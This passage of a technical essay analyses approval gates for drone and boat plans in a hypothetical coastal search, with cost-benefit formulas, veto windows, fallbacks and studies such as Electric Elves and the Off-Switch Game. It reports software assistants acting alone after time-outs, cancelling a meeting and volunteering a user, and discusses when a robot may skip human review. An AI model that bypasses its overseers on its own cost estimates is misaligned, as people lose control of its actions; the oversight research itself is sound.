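Holding is better if its average is higher. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

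p·q·L > c·T + (1 − p)·r·G

The left side is the average loss that the review prevents. The right side is the loss from the delay plus the average value of the good plans that the operator rejects.

The rule assumes that the vehicles have a safe fallback to follow while they wait or if the operator rejects the plan. If a drone will fly into the helicopter's corridor unless it receives a new plan, waiting is dangerous, and a fixed penalty per second does not describe the danger. The rule also assumes that a good plan will still be good when the operator accepts it. It applies the same penalty to every second of delay, so the calculation only requires the mean wait, however much individual waits vary. If the plan had a deadline, the mean would not be enough.

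The rule leaves out any improvements the operator makes to a plan. In the OPS-USERS experiment, some operators helped the vehicles find more targets than they found with the planner alone. Where operators can do this, the rule undervalues their reviews.

### The coastal search in numbers

Suppose that in the coastal search one plan in 50 is bad (p = 0.02), and the operator catches 70% of the bad plans (q = 0.7) and rejects 5% of the good ones (r = 0.05). A real rescue service would have to measure q and r with planted plans. A bad plan loses 1,000 points, a good one gains 20, and each second of delay subtracts 0.1, so a 200-second delay cancels the gain from a good plan.

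The review prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 14 points. Wrong rejections lose an average of 0.98 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.98 points. The net gain is 13.02 points, so the break-even wait is about 130 seconds. If a bad plan loses only 200 points, the review prevents an average loss of 2.8 points and the break-even wait is about 18 seconds.

The next table shows how many points holding a plan gains or loses on average, compared with releasing it at once. It applies the rule to the queue model's mean waits when plans arrive every 120, 45 or 30 seconds.

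| Mean wait | Bad plan costs 1,000 | Bad plan costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | +9.8 | −1.4 |
| 56 seconds | +7.4 | −3.8 |
| 150 seconds | −2.0 | −13.2 |

The gate is worthwhile only with the larger loss, and then only at the two shorter waits, not at 150 seconds.

The break-even wait is very sensitive to p and q. These are its values when a bad plan costs 1,000 points:

| Catch rate | 0.5% of plans are bad | 1% are bad | 2% are bad |
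|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | Never pays | 4 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 40% | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 70% | 25 seconds | 60 seconds | 130 seconds |
| 90% | 35 seconds | 80 seconds | 170 seconds |

The lowest catch rate is roughly that of Anthropic's testers, who refused about 14% of the dangerous commands. With a reviewer like that, a plan is worth delaying for at most 18 seconds even if 2% of plans are bad, and the review takes 25 seconds. Improving the planner also weakens the case for the gate. If the developers cut the share of bad plans from 2% to 1%, the break-even wait for a good reviewer falls from 130 seconds to 60.

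A quicker review can be worth as much as a more careful one. If a plan arrives every 45 seconds, shortening the review from 25 seconds to 10 would cut the mean wait from 56 seconds to 13 and save 4.3 points per plan. The catch rate could then fall from 70% to about 48% before the quicker review became worse than the slower one.

Each plan at the gate also delays the plans behind it, and the rule does not include that delay. When a plan arrives every 45 seconds, the operator reviews 80 plans an hour. If one more plan arrives each hour, the mean wait rises from 56.3 to 57.1 seconds. The extra plan waits 57 seconds itself and adds about 71 seconds to the combined waits of the other 80. Reviewing it therefore loses nearly 13 points to delay instead of 5.7, which cancels almost all the benefit of the review.

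The operator can avoid much of this delay by reviewing only the risky plans, if the system can identify them. Suppose a quarter of the plans pass near the helicopter's working area and 5% of these are bad, compared with 1% of the others, so that 2% are still bad overall. If a plan arrives every 45 seconds, reviewing them all gains about 740 points per 100 plans over releasing each one immediately. Reviewing only the risky quarter gains about 780 and keeps the operator busy 14% of the time instead of 56%. If a plan arrives every 30 seconds, reviewing them all loses about 200 points per 100 plans, while reviewing only the risky quarter still gains about 770.

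### Releasing, asking or dropping the plan

Besides releasing the plan or holding it for review, the planner could drop it and let the vehicles carry on with their fallback. This option matters in the coastal search because releasing a plan without review loses 0.4 points on average (0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −0.4). When the mean wait is 150 seconds, releasing the plan is better than holding it, but dropping it is slightly better than either.

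Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a general method for choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing. LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or create an appointment, used this method. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted this help.

There are four possible outcomes, since LookOut may act or not, and the user may want the help or not. Horvitz gives each outcome a value and weights it by its probability. Acting and doing nothing have equal average value at one particular probability, called the threshold:

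threshold = harm of unwanted help ÷ (harm of unwanted help + benefit of wanted help)

For example, if an unwanted appointment does three points of harm and a wanted one brings one point of benefit, the program should act only if it is at least 75% sure the appointment is wanted. Asking first is usually less annoying than unwanted help but less convenient than wanted help given without asking. A program that can ask therefore has two thresholds. It does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

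The same method gives a complete rule for the coastal search. With a loss of 1,000 points and the other figures unchanged, the best choice depends on the chance that the plan is bad:

| Mean wait | Release at once | Ask the operator | Drop the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | Below 0.6% | 0.6% to 5.0% | Above 5.0% |
| 56 seconds | Below 0.9% | 0.9% to 4.2% | Above 4.2% |
| 150 seconds | Below 2.0% | Never | Above 2.0% |

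The range in which asking the operator is best shrinks as the wait grows, and disappears at about 127 seconds. A plan with a 6% chance of being bad is not worth sending to the operator at any of these waits, because the operator would miss 30% of bad plans, and the losses from those would be larger than the gains from the good ones. The planner should look for a safer plan instead.

Horvitz notes that the thresholds change with the situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is concentrating on something else, because unwanted help then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because a lack of help then does more harm. Users could also set LookOut's thresholds directly, without assigning a value to each outcome. A rescue service could do the same, for example by requiring the planner to ask about any plan with more than a 1% chance of being bad.

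If the user ignored LookOut's question, it apologized and disappeared after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want the help. This is harmless for a calendar, which the user can still open by hand. But dropping a plan because the operator was on the radio and didn't answer could leave a report of a survivor unchecked.

### Unknown and irreversible losses

The loss from a bad plan is probably the hardest figure to estimate. A designer can work out the range of losses for which the gate is worth the wait, rather than choose an exact value. With the coastal figures and a mean wait of 56 seconds, this range is about 470 to 2,170 points. Below 470, the planner should release the plan at once.

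If a bad plan would lose more than 2,170 points, it should drop the plan, because approval does not make the plan safe enough. With p = 0.02 and a catch rate of 70%, 0.6% of all proposed plans are bad and get approved anyway. At a loss of 2,170 points each, these lose an average of 13 points per proposed plan, as much as the good plans gain after the delay. For larger losses, the designer has to find a better reviewer or a safer planner.

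If the loss varies, the calculation should use the average loss, which can be far from the typical one. Suppose nine bad plans in ten lose 200 points each and the tenth loses 10,000. Judged by the typical loss, the gate is not worth having, but the average loss is 1,180 points, which is well within the range where the gate is worthwhile. A service that estimates the loss from ordinary mishaps will therefore make its gate too weak. The catch rate can also differ between mild and severe faults, in which case the designer should calculate p·q·L for each kind of fault and add the results.

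Mistakes that the operator can correct after release often do not justify a gate. If a drone flies towards the wrong sector for a minute before the operator turns it round, it loses two minutes, or 12 points at 0.1 points per second. Reviewing plans for this mistake would save an average of only 0.17 points and lose 0.98 points through wrongly rejected plans, so the gate would be a net loss even if the review took no time.

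Irreversible actions risk larger losses, but waiting may also do more harm. Suppose that dropping a life raft in the right place is worth 5,000 points, and that wasting the only raft loses 5,000. The drop has a 10% chance of being wrong, and each second of delay loses two points because people are in cold water. With the same operator, review prevents an average loss of 350 points but loses 225 through wrong refusals, so the false rejection rate matters almost as much as the catch rate. The remaining 125 points allow about a minute of waiting.

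Some organizations will refuse to assign a value to a helicopter crew's lives and may forbid release without approval, however long the wait. The calculation is still useful to them for judging whether the protection is worth the loss in performance. At a mean wait of 56 seconds, requiring approval loses 6.6 points per plan through delay and wrong rejections.

### Asking and then taking the decision back

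A decision to hold a plan can be reversed. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied software agents that can ask a person to decide, wait, and then take the decision back. An agent can also get more time for a decision, for instance by postponing the meeting it concerns. They call a planned sequence of such steps a transfer-of-control strategy. For example, "H(5)A" means that the agent gives the human five minutes to decide and then decides by itself.

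They developed the idea after simpler rules failed in Electric Elves, a system that helped a research group at the University of Southern California with its meetings and meals. Each researcher had a software assistant called Friday, which tried to predict whether its user would be on time for a meeting. At first, an assistant that asked its user a question waited indefinitely for the answer, which left colleagues waiting in the meeting room when the user didn't reply. The developers then added a five-minute time-out, after which the assistant acted alone. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out expired, and another volunteered its user for a presentation the user did not want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

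Scerri and colleagues calculate the average value of a strategy from the likely quality of each party's decision, the probability of an answer at each moment, the loss caused by delay, and the losses and gains from getting more time. For each moment at which the person might answer, they take the quality of the person's decision, subtract the loss caused by waiting until then, and multiply by the probability of an answer at that moment. They add up the results, then do the same for the case in which nobody answers and the agent decides.

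An agent should take a decision back when it expects to lose more by waiting longer than it would gain from having the person decide. Time already spent waiting does not affect this choice. In the coastal search, with a loss of 1,000 points, an answer is worth about 13 points more than releasing the plan without one. The planner should therefore hold the plan as long as it expects an answer within about the next two minutes, even if the plan has already waited for three.

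A time-out is useful only if waiting becomes less worthwhile as time passes. If each second of delay does the same harm and an answer is always equally likely to come in the next second, a wait that was worth starting is also worth continuing. In practice, a long silence may mean that the operator has not noticed the request, which makes an answer in the next second less likely. The harm per second can also grow. If a boat drifts at one metre per second in an unknown direction, it could be anywhere within 60 metres of its last known position after one minute, and within 120 metres after two. The second minute adds three times as much sea to search as the first.

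Giving the operator more time helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very high nor very low, according to the same analysis. Extra time adds little if the operator is about to answer anyway, and it is wasted if the operator is unreachable. In the coastal search, the drone could give the operator more time by flying to a safe point just short of the helicopter's corridor, covering most of the distance to the inlet while the operator decides.

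Scerri and colleagues estimated the value of several strategies for the meeting assistants. They assumed that a user took an average of five minutes to answer when in the office and an hour when away from the department, and that the harm from keeping colleagues waiting rose exponentially.

| Meeting and user's location | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, buy time, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
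| Small meeting, away | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, in the office | 14.6 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, away | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277 in the best of these four cases and far worse in the others. These losses are so large because the assumed penalty for waiting grows exponentially. The differences between the rows are more informative. Asking a nearby user about a small meeting almost triples the value, while asking an absent user about a large one adds nothing. A fixed rule such as "ask, then act after five minutes" will therefore work well in some situations and poorly in others.

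To test whether this was only true of meetings, the researchers generated random groups of three to 25 possible decision makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When delay did little harm, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and wait. When delay was very harmful, the agent usually did best by asking briefly and then deciding. Longer strategies were most useful when the harm from delay was moderate.

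The assistants chose their strategies with a Markov decision process, which finds the best action in each situation by accounting for what may happen next. They asked in the most situations when the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting was intermediate. When the penalty was low, a wrong guess did little harm, so the assistant could decide alone, and when it was very high, the assistant could not risk a slow answer.

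Ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings in that time. Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated the serious mistakes of the old one, and that its remaining errors were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. This is encouraging evidence from daily use, but the developers were among the users and there was no comparison group. A badly timed question about a meeting also does much less harm than a badly timed release of a plan.

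Users could also forbid an assistant to take certain actions, whatever their calculated value. Some users banned meetings at lunchtime, and some required the assistant to ask them first in particular situations. An operator could similarly forbid the planner to drop the life raft without approval, but let it choose its own strategy for routine changes.

Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, later applied transfer-of-control strategies to a group of many unmanned aircraft and a few people. A software agent carried each coordination decision around the group and either got an answer from a person or made the decision itself.

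Planning for many possible moments takes a lot of computation. The meeting assistants needed to consider 2,800 situations for each meeting, largely because the developers had divided time so finely. Coarser time steps reduce the computation but make the plan less exact. A planner that can take a decision back only every 30 seconds has to act at 30 or 60 seconds, even if 40 would be best. A later version by Schurr, Marecki and Tambe avoids this by treating time as continuous. It also lets an agent interrupt an action already under way.

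In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) propose using transfer-of-control strategies for today's AI agents. They argue that the models must account for uncertain results, whether an action can be reversed, what the agent is permitted to do and whether a person is available.

### Deferring to a fallible operator

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses a more abstract version of the choice between releasing a plan, dropping it and asking a human. In the game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure whether a particular action would help. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Acting gives the human a value U, which may be negative, and switching off gives zero.

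The benefit of asking is the average value of the actions the human allows, minus the value of the robot's best choice without asking. If the human always allows helpful actions and stops harmful ones, this benefit is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks its action could be either helpful or harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision maker worse off on average.

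With the coastal figures, asking the human is worth much less when the human makes mistakes. A perfect operator approves every good plan and rejects every bad one, for an average of 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 points. The best choice without asking is to drop the plan, which scores zero, so asking gains 19.6 points. With a catch rate of 70% and a false rejection rate of 5%, it gains 12.6 points. The game does not deduct points for waiting, but at 0.1 points per second, a wait of 126 seconds would cancel that gain. The release rule gives a slightly longer limit of 130 seconds because it compares asking with releasing the plan unasked, which scores slightly less than dropping it.

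A sufficiently poor reviewer makes asking harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They derive a condition for when asking helps if the robot's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

σ² × responsiveness > |μ| × chance of a correction

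Responsiveness is how quickly, on average, the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Asking the human is therefore most useful when the robot is uncertain and the human is much more likely to allow good actions than bad ones.

To see the effect of the planner's uncertainty, suppose it expects a plan to gain 10 points, and a somewhat unreliable operator approves 73% of plans that gain 10 points and 27% of those that lose 10. If the standard deviation of the planner's estimate is 20 points, asking the operator gains about 2.1 points, enough to offset a 21-second wait. If it is 5 points, asking loses about 2.3 points even with no delay. The operator is equally reliable in both cases, but when the planner is more certain, most of the plans the operator refuses are good ones.

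This formula is probably too optimistic for an approval gate. In the formula, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, but most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A normal distribution also fits poorly when plans usually gain a little and occasionally cause a disaster. The simpler calculation, with separate rates for catching bad plans and rejecting good ones, avoids both problems.

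The game also gives the human better information than an operator usually has. In the version set out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the human knows the value of the action and the robot does not. In the coastal search, the operator knows about the helicopter, but the planner has better data on the batteries. In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information, while a real planner might check a live feed of aircraft positions before requesting human input.

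Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident robot is hard to correct and that one with too little confidence achieves less, especially when it has many actions to choose from. The planner's own estimate of p may therefore be the wrong one for an approval gate to use. A planner with no record of the helicopter's corridor would calculate that a route through it was safe and, under the release rule, send the plan without asking. A rescue service could instead estimate p from the share of past plans that turned out to be bad, and raise the estimate when something changes that the planner's data may not include, such as another aircraft joining the search.

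## Waiting for a yes, or acting unless someone objects

The release rule compares average gains and losses, but a gate also has to handle cases where the operator doesn't answer. In those cases, management by consent blocks even a good plan, while management by exception releases even a bad one.

| The operator is | Under consent | Under exception |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Plans go out after a review | The same, if the review ends before the veto time does |
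| Busy | Plans wait until the operator is free | Plans go out unread |
| Absent | No plan goes out | Every plan goes out unread |

The two designs are nearly the same as long as the operator keeps up. Suppose the operator of the coastal search catches 70% of the bad plans they review, but finishes only 60% of reviews within the veto time. Under consent, the operator still catches 70% of bad plans, but the vehicles wait longer. Under exception, the catch rate falls to 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, because the other plans are released before the operator finishes reviewing them.

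If the operator is absent, acting unless someone objects is worse than having no gate, because the vehicles wait out the veto time and then carry out a plan that no one has checked. With a 30-second window and the loss of 0.1 points per second assumed earlier, each plan loses three points to the delay.

### Experiments with several aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two designs in 2002. McCarley and Wickens describe the experiment in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*. Participants supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft that had to find four targets, three enemy and one friendly, while avoiding enemy fire. Some handled events without automation. Others had a decision aid that acted only with their consent, or one that acted unless they objected. The aid's advice was correct either 100% or 95% of the time.

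Consent gave the best results on the main measure, the number of enemy targets destroyed per missile fired. Exception did about as well as working without the aid. Under consent, participants were also more likely to notice the aid's false alarms and felt better informed about the situation. Under exception, they felt especially poorly informed when the aid was sometimes wrong. However, with the imperfect aid, participants rated their workload higher under consent than under exception.

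Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, describe this as a clear performance advantage for consent. However, the main measure favours caution. A missile fired at nothing lowers the score, but one that hits its target late counts as much as one that hits on time, so the measure leaves out much of the harm that waiting can do.

A second study, by Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues in 2004, found no consistent difference. Participants supervised two or four aircraft, checked images for targets and dealt with new routes. Under exception, they had 40 seconds to stop the automation's decision about an image and 15 seconds to stop a route change. Many carried out the recommendation themselves before the time ran out, more often with two aircraft than with four. McCarley and Wickens suggest that the long time limits may explain the result. Participants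 who act before the deadline are, in effect, working under consent.

The same thing probably happened in an experiment at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. Reynolds (2009), in *The Effect of Pilot and Air Traffic Control Experiences & Automation Management*, tested 24 students, eight each from pilot training, air traffic control training and human factors. They checked images in which software had marked the vehicles it classed as threats. The software was correct 80% of the time. Each student completed one mission under consent and one under exception, with 15 seconds to intervene.

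The students were 95.5% accurate under consent and 95.6% accurate under exception, so they corrected at least three quarters of the software's errors in both. They averaged 3.5 seconds per image under consent and 3.7 under exception, so the 15-second limit can rarely have mattered. Reynolds found no significant difference in workload or awareness of the situation either. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy of about two percentage points either way. This makes a large difference unlikely for attentive people with an easy task, but the experiment does not show what happens when operators cannot keep up.

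Rebensky and colleagues used a design in which silence always had an effect. In their experiment, 41 people each supervised four simulated drones that searched for soldiers and labelled them friendly, enemy or neutral. The participants also had to choose a route free of enemies for a convoy. Each completed four five-minute missions, one for each way of working:

| Who labelled the targets | Targets correct | Workload rating | Wrong routes chosen |
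|---|---|---|---|
| The person, without advice | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 of 41 |
| The person, with a suggestion from the drone | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 of 41 |
| The drone, once the person confirmed | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 of 41 |
| The drone, with later correction possible | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 of 41 |

In the last condition, called "veto", the drone's label took effect at once and the person could change it afterwards, which is level 7 on the ten-level scale. Despite its name, the condition had no countdown. Overall accuracy and workload did not differ significantly between veto and consent, but under veto participants left more of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected and found fewer of the targets that the drones had missed.

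Overall scores can be similar despite such a difference because the drones were usually right. Each mission had two wrong labels among 24 targets, so overlooking one lowered the score by only about four percentage points. Rebensky and colleagues also excluded six people whose trust in the drones, or distrust of them, was far from average. This may have removed some of those most likely to accept or check everything.

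No approach did best in all the experiments, partly because operators differed in how often they failed to answer in time and in how much harm this did. In the MIT experiment on wait times, management by exception led to the least waiting. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that the two studies by Ruff and colleagues did not separate the automation of flying and navigation from that of managing the mission, so the results cannot show which of these decisions benefit from consent.

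### Approving a plan without understanding it

Requiring consent ensures that someone approves a plan, but not that they understand it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a conflict, in which either the clearance had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was going to carry it out inappropriately.

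The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and so let the automation proceed, especially when they were short of time. They had the most trouble with how the automation handled a clearance, particularly when it did more than they expected. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation also contributed to missed conflicts. The effect of low trust is surprising, since one might expect a distrustful pilot to check more carefully.

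Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, offers an explanation for the unexpected actions. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check only the instruments that show whether the system is doing what they asked, so they can miss anything else it does. On some aircraft, for example, changing the landing runway in the flight computer also deletes the height limits for the descent. Pilots who do not expect this often fail to check for it.

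People can miss an error even when they look in the right place. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed missed the error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

An operator could make the same mistake at an approval gate. Suppose the operator of the coastal search asks for a quicker inspection of the inlet, and the planner offers a plan that sends the rotor drone there at once. The operator checks that the drone is going to the inlet and accepts the plan, without noticing that it also moves the surface boat away from the headland, where the boat is relaying radio messages. A list headed "also changed" would draw attention to changes the operator did not ask for, which making them press a second button would not do.

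### The length of the veto window

Ruff and colleagues tested shorter veto windows in a second experiment in 2004. This time, participants always supervised four aircraft, and the routing task was harder. They had either 15 or 40 seconds to stop a decision about an image, and either 10 or 15 seconds to stop a route change. When the automation acted unless someone objected, the shorter limits raised workload and lowered performance on both tasks. Participants worked faster, but the automation still acted more often before they had answered. When the automation needed their consent, participants' ratings were similar whatever the limit.

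In the coastal search, a short window can cause the operator to miss many more bad plans because they may not finish the review in time. Suppose that reviews vary in length as in the queue model, with a mean of 25 seconds, and that the operator catches 70% of the bad plans they finish reviewing. The share of reviews that end within t seconds is then 1 − e^(−t/25). The table gives the share of all bad plans that the operator catches under exception.

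| Veto window | Operator free at once | Operator busy for the first 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 23% | 0% |
| 15 seconds | 32% | 0% |
| 30 seconds | 49% | 23% |
| 60 seconds | 64% | 56% |
| 120 seconds | 69% | 69% |

These figures are optimistic for the short windows because they assume that people review as carefully with ten seconds left as with a minute. The experiment by Ruff and colleagues suggests that people do not.

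A hold button helps because the operator only has to notice the plan before the countdown ends, not finish judging it. In the Embry-Riddle experiment, pressing "hold" reset the countdown to 15 seconds, so the time could still run out if the operator turned to something else. A button that stopped the countdown altogether would prevent this by switching that one plan from exception to consent, but the operator could then forget the plan and leave it waiting indefinitely.

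A veto window must give the operator time to notice the plan, review it and get a veto to the vehicle, and it must end before the vehicle has to act. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres per second is 1,500 metres from the helicopter's corridor when the planner proposes turning it away. The drone will reach the corridor in 60 seconds. If the operator needs ten seconds to notice the plan and an average of 25 to review it, and the radio link adds two, a veto after an average review would arrive in time. At 500 metres the drone has only 20 seconds, which is too short for the operator to review the plan and veto it. For such cases, the designer should decide in advance whether the drone turns or flies on if the operator doesn't respond.

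When a collision is close, acting unless someone objects can be safer than waiting for approval. In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern studied this at NASA with six licensed pilots. Each flew one simulated unmanned aircraft in busy airspace near Los Angeles, and a collision-alert system issued instructions to climb or descend. In the exception mode, the pilot could click to accept or reject the manoeuvre, and the system carried it out automatically after five seconds without a response.

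Pilots answered in an average of 3.5 seconds in this mode, compared with 10.8 and 12.2 seconds in two modes where they entered the new altitude themselves. They complied with 90% of the alerts, compared with 74% and 64% in the other two. But the study had no consent mode, so it does not show that exception is better than consent. Replacing several steps with one click may explain most of the gain. The study also did not measure whether pilots were right to refuse the other alerts.

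In the exception mode, the pilots answered about 96% of the alerts themselves, so the time-out mattered for roughly one alert in 25. If the system had required consent, the aircraft would have stayed on course in those cases. Kenny and Fern say that a satellite link can delay a response by up to two seconds. With the full two-second delay, an average response would reach the aircraft after about 5.5 seconds, which would be too late for a veto if the countdown ran on the aircraft.

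### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot losses show why a veto window shouldn't be judged by its length alone. The Patriot operators and the Embry-Riddle students both had about 15 seconds. The students used less than four to check an image, which contained everything they needed and showed threats and harmless vehicles in different colours.

A Patriot operator who doubted the unreliable display needed evidence from another source, such as a radio call to someone who knew where friendly aircraft were flying. Such a call can easily take more than 15 seconds. When the time runs out, a system that acts unless someone objects will go ahead whether the operator is satisfied, is still looking for evidence, or has left the room.

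If the system had required consent, it would have held fire when the operator was silent, but a slow answer could then have left troops undefended against a real missile. When either default can kill people, changing it only changes who is at risk. For any veto window, designers should measure how long operators take to discover that the display is wrong, as well as how long they take to agree with it when it is right.

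### What a vehicle does when no answer comes

Every gate needs a fallback for when no plan is released. Under consent, the fallback applies when the operator is slow to answer, and under exception, when the operator vetoes a plan without offering another. None of the usual fallbacks is always safe.

Holding position prevents the vehicle from starting anything new, but it uses energy. Suppose the rotor drone has 20 minutes of battery left, needs nine minutes to fly home and must keep four in reserve. It can hover for seven minutes, or less if the headwind grows. The drone has to calculate this limit and leave in time without being told, because the operator may have forgotten about the drone. Cummings and Mitchell describe an overloaded operator who left an aircraft circling at a target for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following its plan. A drone is also in more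 danger if it stops inside the helicopter's corridor than if it flies straight through.

Continuing the last approved plan wastes less time, and the operator has at least agreed to that plan. This is a good fallback when the new plan only adds an opportunity, such as a floating object to check, but a bad one when the old plan has become dangerous and the planner has replanned to, for example, turn a drone away from the corridor. The planner could therefore attach a reason to each request and use it to choose the fallback, continuing the old plan after a new opportunity and stopping short after a new hazard. This fails if the planner has no record of the hazard.

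Returning to base protects the vehicle but abandons its task. The route home also needs checking, since the shortest way back from the inlet may cross the same corridor. If several vehicles turn back together, they need different heights or arrival times to stay apart. Automatic return is especially unsuitable for the surface boat, because if it leaves the headland when nobody answers its request, other vehicles may lose the radio link it relays and may then turn back too.

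Passing the request to another person helps if the first operator is busy or has not noticed it. But the second person needs time to catch up, and Porat and colleagues warn that switching between vehicles or tasks can reduce operators' awareness of the situation and add to their workload. If the second person needs 40 seconds to catch up and 25 to review the plan, the system has to pass on the request at least 65 seconds before the decision is due. It should also remove the request from the first operator's screen, or the vehicle could receive two different answers.

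The remaining fallback, used in management by exception, is to execute the plan if no one objects. This is reasonable when doing nothing is more dangerous than a wrong action, as when two aircraft are about to collide. It is unsafe for an irreversible act such as dropping the life raft.

A vehicle can also go through several fallbacks in turn. While the plan for the inlet is awaiting approval, a drone could finish its current sector, fly to a safe point short of the corridor and circle there. If no one answered after a minute, the system could alert a second operator. The drone would turn for home when its battery reached the limit, whether or not anyone had replied.

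### When the link fails

Reynolds defines a lost link as the control station's loss of the uplink to the aircraft, the downlink from it, or both. The operator can then no longer control the aircraft, monitor it, or do either. If the downlink fails at an approval gate, the vehicle's request never reaches the operator. If the uplink fails, the operator may see the request and press "reject", but the vehicle does not receive the answer.

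In both cases the vehicle receives no reply. If it runs its own countdown under exception, it will carry out a plan that nobody has seen, or one that the operator has already rejected. A safer design would start the countdown only after the control station confirmed that the request was on the screen. The station would also send the vehicle a regular signal, and the vehicle would cancel the countdown if that signal stopped. The vehicle could then distinguish a silent operator from a broken link, but it still could not tell whether the operator had looked at the screen.

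The danger is smaller if the gate is on the ground, as in OPS-USERS. A vehicle that has lost its uplink then can't receive a new plan from the ground, whether the gate requires approval or releases plans unless someone objects. The vehicle keeps its last approved tasks, but the operator can't call it back if those tasks become dangerous.

Each vehicle therefore has to have its instructions for a lost link on board before the link fails, and the operator should approve them along with the plan. Under these instructions, a drone in the coastal search might finish its current leg, wait one minute for the link to return, and then fly home at a set height along a route that avoids the corridor. The surface boat might stay at the headland until its fuel reached a set level, because other vehicles depend on it. If the helicopter crew later moved the corridor, the operator would also need to change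 the stored routes, but a drone already out of contact would still follow its old one.

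## Plans that go out of date before they are released

A plan can become stale while it waits for approval, even when every radio link works. A plan is stale if its assumptions were true when the planner made it but no longer hold when the system releases it. Vehicles that follow a stale plan can go to the wrong place or run short of power, even if the operator reviewed it carefully and had good reasons to accept it.

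### What changes during the wait

Suppose that in the coastal search a ferry crew sees a small boat that may be the missing one, moving at 5 metres per second, and then loses sight of it. The planner proposes sending a fixed-wing drone to the position the crew reported. If nobody knows the boat's heading, after t seconds it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 5t metres and an area of π × (5t)² square metres. The table uses the three mean waits from the queue model.

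| Wait | Distance the boat may have moved | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 160 metres | 0.08 square kilometres |
| 56 seconds | 280 metres | 0.25 square kilometres |
| 150 seconds | 750 metres | 1.8 square kilometres |

The longest wait is less than five times the shortest, but it makes the search area 22 times as large. A drone flying at 25 metres per second with a camera strip 400 metres wide searches 0.01 square kilometres per second, and after about 64 seconds the circle grows faster than the drone can search it. A plan that needed one drone when it was made may therefore need two by the time the operator accepts it. If the ferry crew know the boat's heading to within 30 degrees either way, only a sixth of the circle needs searching, or about 0.3 square kilometres after 150 seconds.

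Batteries set a sharper limit. Suppose the rotor drone is hovering with 20 minutes of power left. The inspection and the flight home take 15 minutes, and the drone must keep 4 minutes in reserve, so the plan has one minute to spare. The plan is still just possible after a 56-second wait, but after 150 seconds the drone is 90 seconds short.

A vehicle may also drop out during the review. If the surface boat's engine fails and it drifts away from the headland, drones that rely on it to relay messages can no longer follow their routes safely, even though the drones themselves still work. A plan can also go out of date because the system releases another one first. Two plans might each send a different drone through the same gap beside the helicopter's corridor at the same time and height. Either plan is safe alone, but releasing one makes the other unsafe.

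Slow planning adds to the delay. *Multi-Robot Task Planning to Secure Human Group Progress* (Godet, Lesire and Bit-Monnot, 2023) describes a planner for a French Army challenge in which four operators used nine unmanned vehicles to find a safe route for an armoured vehicle. The operator could edit each plan before approving it. In a small test case, the first version of the planner took 334 seconds to find the best plan, then 328 and 309 seconds to find two replacements as robots discovered obstacles. Those obstacles were stationary, whereas the boat in the coastal search could have reached any point in an area of 7.5 square kilometres within 309 seconds.

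The robots in the challenge also tended to report false obstacles alongside real ones, so the operator had to confirm each obstacle before the planner considered it. The system then replanned only when the operator asked. Confirmation kept false reports out of the plan, but a real obstacle could make the plan out of date some time before the obstacle appeared in the planner's data.

Plans for a large team of robots can need changing more than once a minute. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, simulated 40 robots dealing with fires, leaks and casualties at a chemical plant. In 11 minutes, the system had to change a plan 17 times. Six times the robots could not find something the plan needed, five times they found a new resource, and six times they found a closer one. In one case, a closer water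 source cut a job from 40 seconds to 23.

### From acceptance to release

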